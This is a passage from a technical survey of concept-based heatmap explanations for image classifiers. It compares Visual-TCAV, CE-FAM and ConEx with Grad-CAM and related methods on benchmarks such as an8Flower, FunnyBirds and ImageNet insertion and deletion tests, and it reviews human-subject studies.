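M is the concept map. G₁, G₂ and so on are the units' shares of the class score at each cell. The weights p₁, p₂ and so on are the entries of the averaged concept vector, with negative entries set to zero and the largest scaled to 1.

In the two-unit network from the CAM example, unit 1 responds only in the top left corner and unit 2 only in the bottom right. Suppose the averaged vector for "whiskers" is (2, 1), which is scaled to (1, 0.5), and the concept's map is 1 in both corners.

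| Class | Share of unit 1 | Share of unit 2 | Attribution of "whiskers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 |
| "Dog" | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

The attributions of different concepts don't add up to the class score. If the user also tested "cat's face" and it had the same vector and map, it would also get 0.625 for "cat", and the two would total 1.25, more than the units' combined 0.75. The researchers accept this because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" naturally overlap, but the method therefore has no residual to show what the chosen concepts leave out.

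When a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" score. The concept also had a high attribution in real dalmatian photographs, so the researchers suspect that the network relies on spots as a shortcut.

### A test with coloured tags

To compare attributions with a known answer, the researchers trained five small networks to distinguish cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They added a tag, a coloured square with a letter ("C", "T" or "Z"), to a share of the training photographs that ranged from none to all. They then tested the networks on photographs with the wrong tags. A network was relying on the object if its accuracy stayed high and on the tag if its accuracy collapsed.

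Visual-TCAV's attributions mostly followed these changes. In the networks trained with tags, TCAV scores stayed high for both objects and tags even as accuracy fell, as one would expect from a score based only on signs.

The network trained entirely on tagged photographs labelled any image without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra and had not learned the "Z" tag. Visual-TCAV correctly gave "Z" an attribution of almost zero, but someone who tested only that concept wouldn't have learned that the network relied on the absence of the other two tags.

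The researchers also asked GPT-5, a language model, to judge from each method's explanations whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with integrated gradients. This comparison favours Visual-TCAV because its explanations listed an attribution for each named concept, while the other two methods gave only a heatmap.

### CE-FAM: Grad-CAM for a concept score

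*CE-FAM* (2025) replaces the example photographs with text. It trains a small side network, attached to the classifier, to imitate CLIP. The side network's input is the average of each activation map at several layers. For a ResNet-50, it turns these 3,840 averages into 512 numbers that should match the ones CLIP produces for the same photograph. Comparing them with CLIP's numbers for a phrase such as "a photo of a beak" gives a score for that concept.

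CE-FAM then repeats Grad-CAM's calculation with the concept score in place of the class score:

βₖ = mean of the gradient of the concept score over all cells of Aₖ

Heatmap = ReLU(β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + …)

Each layer gives its own heatmap. For each layer, CE-FAM ranks the units by their importance to the concept, replaces the top units' outputs one by one with the layer's average, and records how far the concept score falls. It then selects the layer with the largest drop.

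CE-FAM first uses the class when it measures the concept's contribution. It masks the same units again and records the class probability instead of the concept score. The contribution is the area under the curve of the drop in probability, and it is negative if the probability rises.

In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. The concept "yellow" had a large negative contribution to the class "indigo bunting", and covering the yellow regions of the photograph corrected the label. This correction supports the result of the intervention on the units, because it came from changing the photograph instead.

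The concept maps are often inaccurate. CE-FAM was tested on Broden's labelled objects, parts, colours and materials, where a map counted as a hit if its agreement with the labelled region was more than halfway between random and ideal. On average across these four types, CE-FAM's selected map was a hit in 15% of cases, compared with 11% for CLIP-Dissect and 5% for WWW, which both match concepts to single units. For colours, however, the hit rate was 15% for CLIP-Dissect and only 4% for CE-FAM. The researchers suggest that colours need only a few units and that adding more introduces noise.

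They had no known answers to check the contributions against. Masking also removes all the information a unit carries. If a unit helps detect both a yellow patch and the shape of a wing, masking it for "yellow" removes evidence about the wing too.

### ConEx: from phrases to a combined heatmap

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process, from choosing the concepts to drawing the heatmap. The language model GPT-4o first lists visible features of each class, such as "yellow beak" or "floppy ears". GroundedSAM, a program that outlines the part of an image a phrase describes, then searches the photographs of that class for each feature.

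Two filters remove unsuitable concepts. A concept must appear in at least 15% of the class's photographs, and the concept masks must overlap the outline of the object with an IoU of at least 20%. The IoU threshold presumably applies to all of a class's masks together, as the published formula implies, since a single part such as a beak rarely covers a fifth of a bird. Both stricter and looser thresholds gave worse results in a test on ImageNet.

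For each remaining concept, ConEx takes 100 segments that show it and 100 segments that show other concepts. It passes each photograph through the network together with its mask and keeps only the activations from inside the segment. The concept vector is again the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. If these means are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector is (2, −1).

ConEx then explains a photograph in four steps:

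1. **Presence.** Weight the activation maps by the concept vector, as in Visual-TCAV, and set negative values to zero. Divide by the highest value that the same weights give for the average concept example, and cap the result at 1.
2. **Relevance.** Trace the class score back to the layer with LRP. Multiply each unit's relevance by its entry in the concept vector, ignoring negative entries, and add up the results at each cell.
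3. **Multiplication.** Multiply the presence map by this relevance. A cell stays bright only if the concept is present there and the units that respond to it were relevant to the class.
4. **Weighting.** Cover the regions where the concept's presence is above average, run the network again, and calculate how much of the class probability has disappeared.

The weight in the last step is:

Weight = (p − p with the concept masked) / p

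If p falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A fall from 0.04 to 0.03 gives the same weight, because the formula measures the proportion lost. (The published version adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

Suppose the concept's presence in two cells is (1, 0.5) and the relevance is (4, 2). Their product is (4, 1), and multiplying by the weight of 0.25 gives (1, 0.25). ConEx sums these weighted maps over all the class's concepts to produce the final heatmap, but a user can also view each map separately.

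The masking step has the same weakness as Score-CAM because it gives two concepts with the same presence map the same weight. Only the relevance step can distinguish them, and only if their concept vectors differ.

ConEx draws these heatmaps only for convolutional networks. For transformers, it measures how well its vectors represent the concepts but doesn't show where the concepts appear in a photograph.

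### Does the way of building the vectors matter?

Elisha and colleagues replaced ConEx's procedure for building concept vectors with those of four other methods and left the rest of the process unchanged. They tested the combined heatmaps with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The insertion test reveals the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap first, which should restore the class probability quickly, so a higher score is better. The deletion test hides those pixels first, so a lower score is better.

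| How the vectors were built | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.21 | 8.34 |
| MCD | 58.16 | 10.22 |
| ICE | 57.92 | 9.83 |
| ACE | 57.45 | 9.58 |
| Visual-TCAV | 56.98 | 10.61 |

ConEx's own vectors did best on both measures, and Visual-TCAV's did worst. Since both methods use a difference of means, the gap probably comes from the examples. Visual-TCAV uses whole photographs, so its vectors can also pick up the background.

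A second comparison supports this. Vectors built from segments had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with the activations of new examples of the concept, compared with 0.59 for vectors built from whole photographs. The segment vectors were also more similar to the gradient of the class score, scoring 27.8 compared with 24.7, apparently out of 100.

If that reading of the scale is right, the cosine is about 0.28, far higher than one would expect from a random direction in a layer with hundreds of units. But a typical concept vector would still account for only about 8% of the gradient's squared length, so most of what affects the class score would lie in other directions.

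The differences in the table are modest, about two points on each measure. The tests score the combined heatmap, so they can't show whether "yellow beak" marks the beak or whether the beak mattered more than the eye. Repeating the tests with random vectors would show how much of the result comes from the concepts and how much from LRP, which supplies the relevance in every row.

### Correlated with the evidence, but not used

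Suppose unit 1 responds to stripes, unit 2 responds to grass, and the "zebra" score depends only on unit 1. If the examples for "grass" all come from photographs of zebras, both units respond more strongly to them than to random photographs, and the concept vector might be (1, 1). Moving along it raises the "zebra" score, so grass would get a high TCAV score. Photographs of empty lawns would give the vector (0, 1), and moving along that vector would not change the "zebra" score.

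TCAV's significance test wouldn't catch this error, because the stripes would raise the score in every run. Cutting out the concept, as ConEx does, removes much of the problem. The choice of negative examples also affects the vector. Elisha and colleagues report better vectors when they exclude negative concepts that resemble the target. Kim and colleagues recommend the opposite for fine distinctions, such as comparing brown hair directly with black hair. A vector for "yellow beak" trained without black beaks among the negatives may simply detect beaks.

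Even with clean examples, Visual-TCAV and ConEx can credit a concept that doesn't affect the class score. Suppose a concept raises one unit and lowers another, so that its vector is (1, −1), and the class weights are (1, 1). Strengthening the concept then leaves the class score unchanged, and TCAV correctly finds no effect. But Visual-TCAV and ConEx both discard the negative entry before linking the concept to the class. If the two units' activations are 3 and 1, the concept is present, and both methods credit it with part of the first unit's share. ConEx's masking weight could reduce this credit, but only if covering the region doesn't change the class score much for other reasons.

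The difference of means can also put the concept in the wrong place. In the earlier example of encoding and decoding directions, a concept raised two units equally while lighting changed only unit 2. The difference of means would be (1, 1), which correctly describes the concept's effect on the activations. But lighting alone could produce activations of (0, 3), giving the presence map a value of 3 where the concept is absent. Visual-TCAV's lower reference level removes some of these false responses, but not unusually strong ones.

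Changing the activations along the vector is a better check. *Visual-TCAV* removed each concept's direction from the last layer's activations wherever it exceeded its average level in random photographs, then gradually restored it. In an ImageNet ResNet, restoring the concept with the highest attribution for a class raised the class score by an average of 4.23 over the test. The second and third concepts raised it by 0.49 and 0.02. The network's output clearly depends on the top directions, but a "grass" vector that also encoded stripes would pass this test too.

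The opposite error is to leave out evidence that the network uses. CRP found that a watermark had helped a network recognize a safe, but a language model asked to describe a safe is unlikely to mention a watermark. ConEx's coverage filter also favours concepts on the object, so it could discard the jerseys that ACE found for "basketball". If a network relies on jerseys, a heatmap showing only the ball would hide the most important evidence, although Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that their heatmaps exclude spurious correlations.

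## Accuracy compared with gradient-based and activation-based heatmaps

Measuring a heatmap's accuracy requires knowing which part of the image the network used, and nobody knows this for an ordinary photograph. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the correct answer for real photographs "fundamentally ill-defined" because a network may learn shortcuts that differ from human intuition. Researchers therefore make artificial images in which only one region identifies the class, or alter an image and record how the network's output changes.

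### Flowers with a known answer

Oramas and colleagues made artificial images for this purpose in their 2019 paper. They wanted an alternative to user studies, which they considered subjective, and to tests of object localization, which ignore evidence in an object's surroundings. Their collection, an8Flower, consists of rendered plants based on a model of an eggplant that comes with the 3D program Anim8or. It has three variants:

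- In single-6c, the flower has one of six colours, and the colour is the class.
- In double-12c, one of the same six colours appears on either the flower or the stem, so the class depends on both the colour and the part.
- In part-2c, the plant has balls on the flower or thorns on the stem. The paper shows heatmaps for this variant but gives no scores.

For each class, the researchers turned the plant through 360 degrees and saved 40 views. Combining five crops with five rotations of each view gave 1,000 images per class. Every image has a mask marking the part that defines its class, so a good heatmap should be bright inside the mask and dark elsewhere.

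They scored the heatmaps by intersection over union (IoU), the measure that Network Dissection uses to match units with labels. A heatmap has many brightness levels, so its IoU depends on how bright a pixel must be to count as marked. Suppose the flower covers 100 pixels:

| Threshold | Pixels marked | Marked pixels inside the flower | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 100 | 100 / 400 = 25% |
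| Medium | 120 | 80 | 80 / 140 = 57% |
| High | 20 | 20 | 20 / 100 = 20% |

The area under the curve of IoU against threshold is roughly the average IoU, here 34%. This heatmap is in the right place but scores this low because its outline fits the flower at only a few thresholds. A low score on this test therefore doesn't mean that most of the heatmap is wrong.

The researchers trained a network similar to their eight-layer MNIST network on each variant and tested seven kinds of heatmap. Three of these are different ways of drawing the units that the μ-lasso selected. The scores are percentages, averaged over five splits of the images into training and test sets. The ± figures presumably show the spread between splits.

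| Heatmap | single-6c | double-12c |
|---|---|---|
| Selected units, corrected guided backpropagation | 22.5 ± 0.82 | 23.2 ± 0.60 |
| Selected units, ordinary guided backpropagation | 21.3 ± 0.77 | 21.9 ± 0.72 |
| Selected units, upsampled activation maps | 16.8 ± 2.63 | 16.1 ± 1.30 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 ± 0.61 | 19.4 ± 0.34 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 19.6 ± 0.65 | 19.7 ± 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 ± 0.25 | 14.8 ± 0.16 |
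| Grad-CAM++ | 15.6 ± 0.57 | 14.6 ± 0.12 |

The full method scored highest on both variants. It differs from Grad-CAM in which units it draws and how it draws them. The three versions with selected units make it possible to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Step | single-6c | double-12c |
|---|---|---|
| From Grad-CAM to upsampled maps of selected units | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| From upsampled maps to guided backpropagation | +4.5 | +5.8 |
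| Correcting the stride | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Total | +5.0 | +8.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the finer drawing. Selecting units made almost no difference when the maps were blurry, and both differences in the first row are within the spread of the upsampled maps. Finer drawing also helped Grad-CAM, which gained 2.4 and 4.6 points when multiplied by guided backpropagation.

The choice of units may matter more when both methods produce fine-grained heatmaps. Applying ordinary guided backpropagation to the selected units beats Guided Grad-CAM by 1.4 points on single-6c and 2.5 on double-12c. But the two methods still produce their heatmaps differently, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a sharp map by a blurry one. The upsampled maps are also at a disadvantage if the μ-lasso selected any fully connected neurons, because these have no activation map to upsample.

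The comparison lacks a row for plain guided backpropagation started from the class score. Guided backpropagation tends to outline whatever is in the image, and an outline of the flower would score fairly well on single-6c whether or not the network used the flower. Double-12c is a better test, since an outline of the whole plant would always include the wrong part. The selected units did slightly better on double-12c than on single-6c, which suggests that they help find the right part. Drawing randomly chosen units in the same way would show how much the selected units help.

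### How far to trust the masks

Draelos and Carin note that if a heatmap method is known to be exact, a low IoU means the network relies on the background or on other objects. Their objection to judging heatmap methods by IoU is weaker for an8Flower, where nothing outside the mask identifies the class.

A more faithful heatmap can still get a lower IoU, because the masks show where the evidence is but not how much of it the network needed. Every petal has the same colour, so a network could recognize a red flower from a small red patch. A faithful heatmap would then mark only that patch and get a low IoU, while a less faithful one that filled the whole flower would score higher.

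All the images also come from a single plant model, so the spread between the five divisions is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on other objects. Oramas and colleagues note that their method, unlike the others, needs an extra training step and a value for μ, and they recommend adding simple user studies.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses the same idea for newer variants of CAM. Its images show filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background doesn't help predict the class, so marking it is an error. Some shapes are very small, which makes them difficult to mark accurately with methods that produce large blobs.

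### Hiding and revealing pixels

For real photographs, the usual measures are the insertion and deletion tests, which Elisha and colleagues used to compare concept vectors. The deletion test replaces the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap with a fixed value such as black, and the insertion test reveals them on a blank or blurred image. In both, the researcher records the network's output for the class at each step and calculates the area under the curve. *Less is More* (2025) argues that measures of this kind should replace human judgement of heatmaps.

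For example, suppose a network gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.9:

| Share of pixels hidden or revealed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the deletion test | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Probability in the insertion test | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives areas under the curves of 31% for deletion and 68% for insertion. A better heatmap would have a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score.

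The weakness of both tests is that the altered images are unlike any in the training data. A photograph with a quarter of its pixels blacked out contains hard edges and flat areas, and the network may respond to them unpredictably. The probability may fall because the evidence is gone or because the black patches look like something else. It may also stay high after the evidence is hidden. If the heatmap fits a bird closely, hiding the bird leaves a hole whose outline may still help the network recognize it.

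Filling the gaps with realistic content from an image generator, or training the network on images with similar gaps, reduces the mismatch between test and training images. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) note in *FunnyBirds* that neither method removes it completely.

### ConEx on ImageNet

Elisha and colleagues used both tests to compare ConEx, which combines the heatmaps of several named concepts, with eight methods that explain the class score directly. These are the main results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, as percentages:

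| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 |
| IIA | 58.03 | 9.53 |
| Score-CAM | 56.92 | 11.97 |
| Ablation-CAM | 56.31 | 12.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.12 | 11.54 |

ConEx also scored best with two other networks and on two more collections, one of birds and one of dogs. It led Grad-CAM by more than four points on each measure. Its lead was much smaller over Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), a 2023 relative of integrated gradients that uses no concepts. Across the nine combinations of network and collection, ConEx led IIA by 0.5 to 1.3 points on insertion and 0.4 to 1.4 on deletion. Three of the four ConEx researchers helped develop IIA.

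The table doesn't include uncertainty estimates, but a second experiment gives a rough idea of the variation. With the same network and image collection, IIA's insertion score in that experiment was 58.39 instead of 58.03, probably because the researchers used a smaller sample of photographs. The difference is about a third of ConEx's lead.

The second experiment tested whether concepts improve an existing heatmap. ConEx normally gets each unit's relevance from LRP. The researchers replaced LRP with other methods, kept the rest of ConEx, and compared the results with the same methods used alone:

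| Method | Insertion alone | Insertion with concepts | Deletion alone | Deletion with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 | 12.68 | 8.92 |
| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 | 15.49 | 9.84 |
| IIA | 58.39 | 58.96 | 9.48 | 8.65 |

This is the most direct evidence that concepts can improve a Grad-CAM heatmap. Grad-CAM with concepts even beat IIA without them. ConEx's usual version, which uses LRP, scored 59.21 and 8.34, but the table has no scores for LRP without concepts, so it doesn't show how much the concepts add to that version.

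The improvement shrinks as the original heatmap gets better, from more than nine points on insertion for SHAP to about half a point for IIA. Adding concepts narrows the gap between the highest and lowest insertion scores among the three methods from almost 11 points to two. The steps that ConEx adds must therefore determine much of the final score, whichever heatmap they start from.

### Weights that resemble the test

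The added masking step, which sets each concept's weight, is very similar to the deletion test. Both cover part of the photograph and measure how far the class probability falls.

Suppose covering the beak halves the probability and covering the tail removes a tenth of it. ConEx gives the beak's map five times the weight of the tail's, so other things being equal, the deletion test hides the beak first and the probability drops immediately. Grad-CAM does not measure the effect of covering a region. Score-CAM does, because it computes its weights from masked photographs, and it also beat Grad-CAM on both measures.

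ConEx can legitimately use masking to choose the weights, because covering a region reveals something about the network. But the deletion score then partly repeats that measurement, including any errors caused by unnatural images. To test what the concepts themselves contribute, one could divide each photograph into arbitrary regions and weight them by masking in the same way. If the scores stayed high, the concepts would be useful as labels but would not explain the better heatmaps.

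Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests with other fillings, including random noise, blur and patches from other photographs. They report that ConEx still outperformed the other methods and that the differences between methods changed by less than 2%, so the result is unlikely to depend on black patches in particular. However, they varied the filling used to compute ConEx's weights as well as the one used in the tests, so the two may still have matched. All the fillings also produce unusual images.

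ConEx also did best at matching outlines people had drawn around objects in ImageNet photographs. With the ResNet-50, its mean IoU was 0.76, compared with 0.75 for IIA and 0.58 for Grad-CAM. These scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, as the researchers partly concede. ConEx discards concepts that don't cover enough of the object, so its heatmaps should overlap with objects even when the network relies on the background.

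### Birds with removable parts

Hesse and colleagues designed FunnyBirds to avoid unnatural images. It contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, rendered with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. Each species is a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The researchers designed three to nine versions of each part, which allow 2,592 combinations, and picked 50 at random.

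The program renders the same bird without a beak instead of covering the beak. The network was trained on such birds, because half of its training images had a random number of parts removed. When the remaining parts fitted several species, training treated all those species as correct. Removing a part therefore takes away evidence without producing an image unlike the network's training images.

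The benchmark adds up the heatmap's values inside each part to get the part's importance. It then calculates three scores from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness** measures whether the heatmap marks enough parts to identify the species. Keeping only the marked parts should preserve the prediction, and removing them should change it. Half of the score is for leaving irrelevant parts and background objects unmarked.
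- **Correctness** removes one part at a time and checks whether the parts that the heatmap ranks highest are those whose removal lowers the class score most.
- **Contrastivity** measures whether the heatmap changes properly with the class. If the bird shares its beak and tail with one species and its wings and feet with another, the heatmap for the first species should give more weight to the beak and tail than the heatmap for the second does, and less to the wings and feet.

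A part counts as marked if it holds more than a certain percentage of the heatmap's total. The benchmark uses the percentage that best balances marking too much against marking too little. Grad-CAM with a ResNet-50 scored 0.80, 0.74 and 0.69 on the three checks for marking enough, averaging 0.74. It also scored 0.74 on the check for irrelevant parts, so its completeness is 0.74.

The correctness score is a rank correlation rescaled so that perfect agreement gives 1, no relation gives 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0. Guessing also gives 0.5 for contrastivity.

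### The missing competitor

Elisha and colleagues ran ConEx on the benchmark's pretrained ResNet-50, along with the five methods that had come closest to it in their pixel tests. Their table leaves out integrated gradients, for which Hesse and colleagues had already published scores on a ResNet-50. Here are both sets of results together:

| Method | Measured by | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
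|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | ConEx team | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| IIA | ConEx team | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Ablation-CAM | ConEx team | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score-CAM | ConEx team | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | ConEx team | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | Benchmark team | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | Benchmark team | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients, signs ignored | Benchmark team | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

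ConEx beats Grad-CAM on every score, regardless of which team's figures are used. But integrated gradients beats ConEx on completeness and contrastivity, and has a higher average (0.81 compared with 0.78 for ConEx). The claim that ConEx achieves the best results on this benchmark is true only among the methods in the ConEx paper's own table.

The two teams also report different contrastivity scores for Grad-CAM, 0.68 and 0.78. The higher score reduces ConEx's lead from 0.24 to 0.14. When the benchmark team trained several networks twice, contrastivity changed by at most 0.07 between runs, and the ConEx team used the network provided. The 0.10 difference therefore probably comes from how each team implemented Grad-CAM or processed its heatmaps.

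The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two methods. Integrated gradients, for example, has one of the lowest insertion scores on ImageNet but does very well on FunnyBirds, possibly because its maps consist of scattered pixels. Revealing those pixels in the insertion test produces an image that looks like noise, whereas FunnyBirds adds up all the values inside a part such as a beak, which averages the noise away.

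When the benchmark team ignored the signs of attribution values, the contrastivity of integrated gradients fell from 0.98 to 0.86, below ConEx's. The team suggests that negative values help to identify regions that don't belong to the class. ConEx discards the negative entries of its concept vectors, and the ReLU in Grad-CAM discards negative cells, so both methods may lose some contrastivity.

### Concepts that match the answer sheet

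ConEx had an advantage on FunnyBirds that it wouldn't have on ordinary photographs. Elisha and colleagues gave it the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail as its concepts, which are exactly the parts the benchmark scores. ConEx could build a separate map for each part, while Grad-CAM had to produce a single map with no information about the parts. On ImageNet, the concepts come from a language model, and its list may omit something the network uses.

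The correctness test also favours masking, because it removes one part at a time and ConEx covers one concept at a time. ConEx's correctness is therefore surprisingly low at 0.64, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.28. Even with the right concepts and a similar intervention, ConEx often ranks the parts in the wrong order. Its coarse concept regions might also cover neighbouring parts, and covering a beak produces a different image from rendering the bird without one.

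Hesse and colleagues found that all the methods they tested were weak on correctness. They suggest that either the methods find important areas but don't reliably show their relative importance, or a heatmap is too crude a description of the network. They also warn that comparing different types of explanation isn't entirely fair, and doubt that a single score can rank methods.

The results also depend on the network. With VGG16 instead of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.91, 0.75 and 0.93, and its average of 0.86 was slightly above the 0.85 for integrated gradients. Elisha and colleagues report FunnyBirds scores for ConEx only with a ResNet-50, so ConEx's rank could also change with another network.

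### Comparisons by other researchers

The teams that proposed the μ-lasso method and ConEx ran the competing methods themselves. The ConEx team used official code with the recommended settings, but the two figures for Grad-CAM show how much results can depend on the details. Independent comparisons would be more convincing, but few include concept-based heatmaps.

Akpudo and colleagues come close to one in their 2025 paper. They proposed a concept method of their own, TraNCE, but their tests also included Grad-CAM and the older concept method ICE, so they had no direct stake in which of those two did better. They reported fidelity and coherence for four classes:

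| Class | Fidelity of Grad-CAM | Fidelity of ICE | Coherence of Grad-CAM | Coherence of ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian kelpie | 90.3% | 94.7% | 76.1% | 99.5% |
| Chihuahua | 94.6% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 99.5% |
| Macaw | 94.2% | 93.3% | 84.0% | 99.4% |
| Eagle | 94.2% | 98.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% |

ICE and Grad-CAM each had the higher fidelity on two of the four classes. ICE's combined score was higher on all four because of its coherence, which measures how consistent the explanations are. Coherence relies on the predictions of concept vectors, which Grad-CAM doesn't have, so it may not suit both methods equally.

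Eigen-CAM also has exactly the same fidelity and coherence for the kelpie as for the chihuahua, which is odd. Four classes would be too few for a general ranking in any case.

A larger independent study, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), ranked 23 methods on ImageNet networks. Its test deletes parts of an image while keeping the altered images within the range the network was trained on. Integrated gradients could surpass CAM-based methods and methods that hide parts of the image, and the signs of the attribution values mattered more than researchers had assumed. Both findings agree with FunnyBirds and cast doubt on rankings that rely on pixel insertion alone.

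In their August 2026 review, Eshghi and colleagues note that even papers on gradient-based heatmaps use different benchmarks. One variant, LIFT-CAM, scores better than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on insertion and deletion, while another, Integrated Grad-CAM, has a better localization score on a different dataset. They conclude that each improves a different part of the procedure and neither is better in general.

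### Testing the concepts themselves

These scores don't measure whether the separate concept maps are right. *CE-FAM* has no known answers to check concept contributions against, so it relies on examples. In one, the concept "fish" had a large contribution, and masking the units for "fish" caused a significant drop in the classification score. But CE-FAM calculates the contribution from that same drop, so the agreement isn't independent evidence.

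FunnyBirds could provide an approximate answer, because removing the beak shows how much the class score depends on it. One could compare the change in score with the contribution a method assigns to "beak". The comparison would work best when the network treats each part separately, as Hesse and colleagues assume for their own scores. If the beak and the tail were each enough to identify a species, removing either one would barely change the class score, so both would look unimportant even though the network uses them.

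## What people can do with these explanations

Asking people to rate an explanation can give a different result from testing whether it helps them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested explanations of classifiers for text and tables. Users rated explanations that combined several methods among the best, but these did not clearly help them predict the classifiers' outputs. In the black-border study, people using CRP gave the most accurate answers but rated its explanations the least clear.

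### Choosing the more reasonable explanation

Zhou and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare two explanations of the same scene label. Workers saw the explanations as coming from "Robot A" and "Robot B" and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. Each explanation had up to four heatmaps, shown as masks that highlighted the brightest 20% of pixels, and a heatmap could be labeled with a concept name.

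The researchers compared IBD with CAM, Grad-CAM and Network Dissection on four networks. For each network and pair of methods, at least 40 workers made 200 comparisons in total. On average, the workers found IBD more reasonable than the other methods for all four networks.

CAM and Grad-CAM gave the workers one unlabeled heatmap, while IBD gave them several labeled ones. Some workers based their preference on this difference alone. In one comparison of CAM and IBD, a worker preferred CAM because it was simpler, and another preferred IBD because it provided more pictures and details.

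The comparison with Network Dissection is fairer because both methods produce several named heatmaps. One worker preferred IBD's explanation of a locker room because it covered more of the things usually found there. But the network may not have used those things. If it had recognized the room from a watermark, a faithful explanation would probably have looked less reasonable.

Newer studies still ask people which explanations they prefer. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people to compare heatmaps from Grad-CAM and three variants of SHAP and pick the clearest and most accurate explanation. The instructions were to choose heatmaps that accurately marked the relevant pixels without covering too much. Participants could not know which pixels the network had used, so they could only judge which ones looked relevant to them.

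### Recognizing the class and the better network

Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that contained exactly two labelled kinds of object, drew a heatmap for one kind in each photograph, and asked 43 workers which of the two it showed. The test used 90 combinations of photograph and object.

| Map | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when combined with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% | 61.23% |
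| DeconvNet | 53.33% | 61.23% |

Guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time. With only 90 combinations, 44% and 53% are both compatible with guessing, which fits the later finding that these maps hardly depend on the class. Adding Grad-CAM helped, but workers still chose the wrong object almost 40% of the time. The study did not test plain Grad-CAM heatmaps.

In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and VGG-16 and rated which network seemed more reliable. VGG-16 was the better classifier, with a mean average precision of 79.09 compared with 69.20 for AlexNet, but the researchers used only photographs both networks labelled correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive ratings meant that VGG-16 seemed more reliable, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

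Workers therefore showed most of their preference for VGG-16 even without Grad-CAM. They may have preferred it for its cleaner pictures, since guided backpropagation reconstructs the photograph more easily with small filters, and VGG-16's first filters are much smaller than AlexNet's.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment with IBD. Workers saw a photograph that two networks had given the same label. The same method explained both predictions, so neither network benefited from a longer kind of explanation. One network was always ResNet-50, and with IBD, workers tended to trust it more than AlexNet, VGG16 or ResNet-18. IBD performed about as well as Grad-CAM or marginally better, and it outperformed CAM. As a control, the researchers included a copy of ResNet-50 with all its filters flipped left to right, and workers mostly rated the copy and the original as equal.

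However, IBD's concept classifiers were less accurate on the weaker networks, so workers may have picked the better network partly because IBD labelled that network's evidence more accurately.

### Matching a concept to its examples

Elisha and colleagues tested whether people understand individual concepts. Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by ten typical examples. They had to choose the candidate that matched the highlighted area. They also marked which candidates they recognized and described those in one or two words.

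Each of the 58 participants worked through 15 examples covering three methods and five ImageNet classes. The similarity scores in the table come from word vectors, which place words with related meanings close together.

| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 72.13% | 58.47% | 34.32% |
| Concepts that participants recognized | 70.48% | 49.51% | 62.28% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
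| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

ConEx did best on all four measures (lower is better on the last), by statistically significant margins. The percentages of correct matches are hard to compare with guessing because participants could choose up to three candidates or none. One random choice would be right 20% of the time, and three would include the right answer 60% of the time.

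Unlike the concepts of ACE and MCD, ConEx's concepts start as phrases from a language model, so it isn't surprising that people recognize and describe them more easily. The task also doesn't involve the network's prediction, so a concept that had no effect on the class score could get a perfect result.

Participants also rated ConEx's concept sets for ten classes, giving them 8.3 out of 10 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they fitted the class. The language model had chosen the phrases to describe those classes, so here too a good fit was likely regardless of what the network had learned.

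### Spotting a wrong prediction

An explanation would be valuable if it helped people notice when the network was wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested this in 19 studies with 50 participants each. They covered four methods, none of which draws heatmaps for named concepts:

- Grad-CAM.
- BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches and so produces its own heatmap for each class.
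- ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of the photograph with typical patches from its training images.
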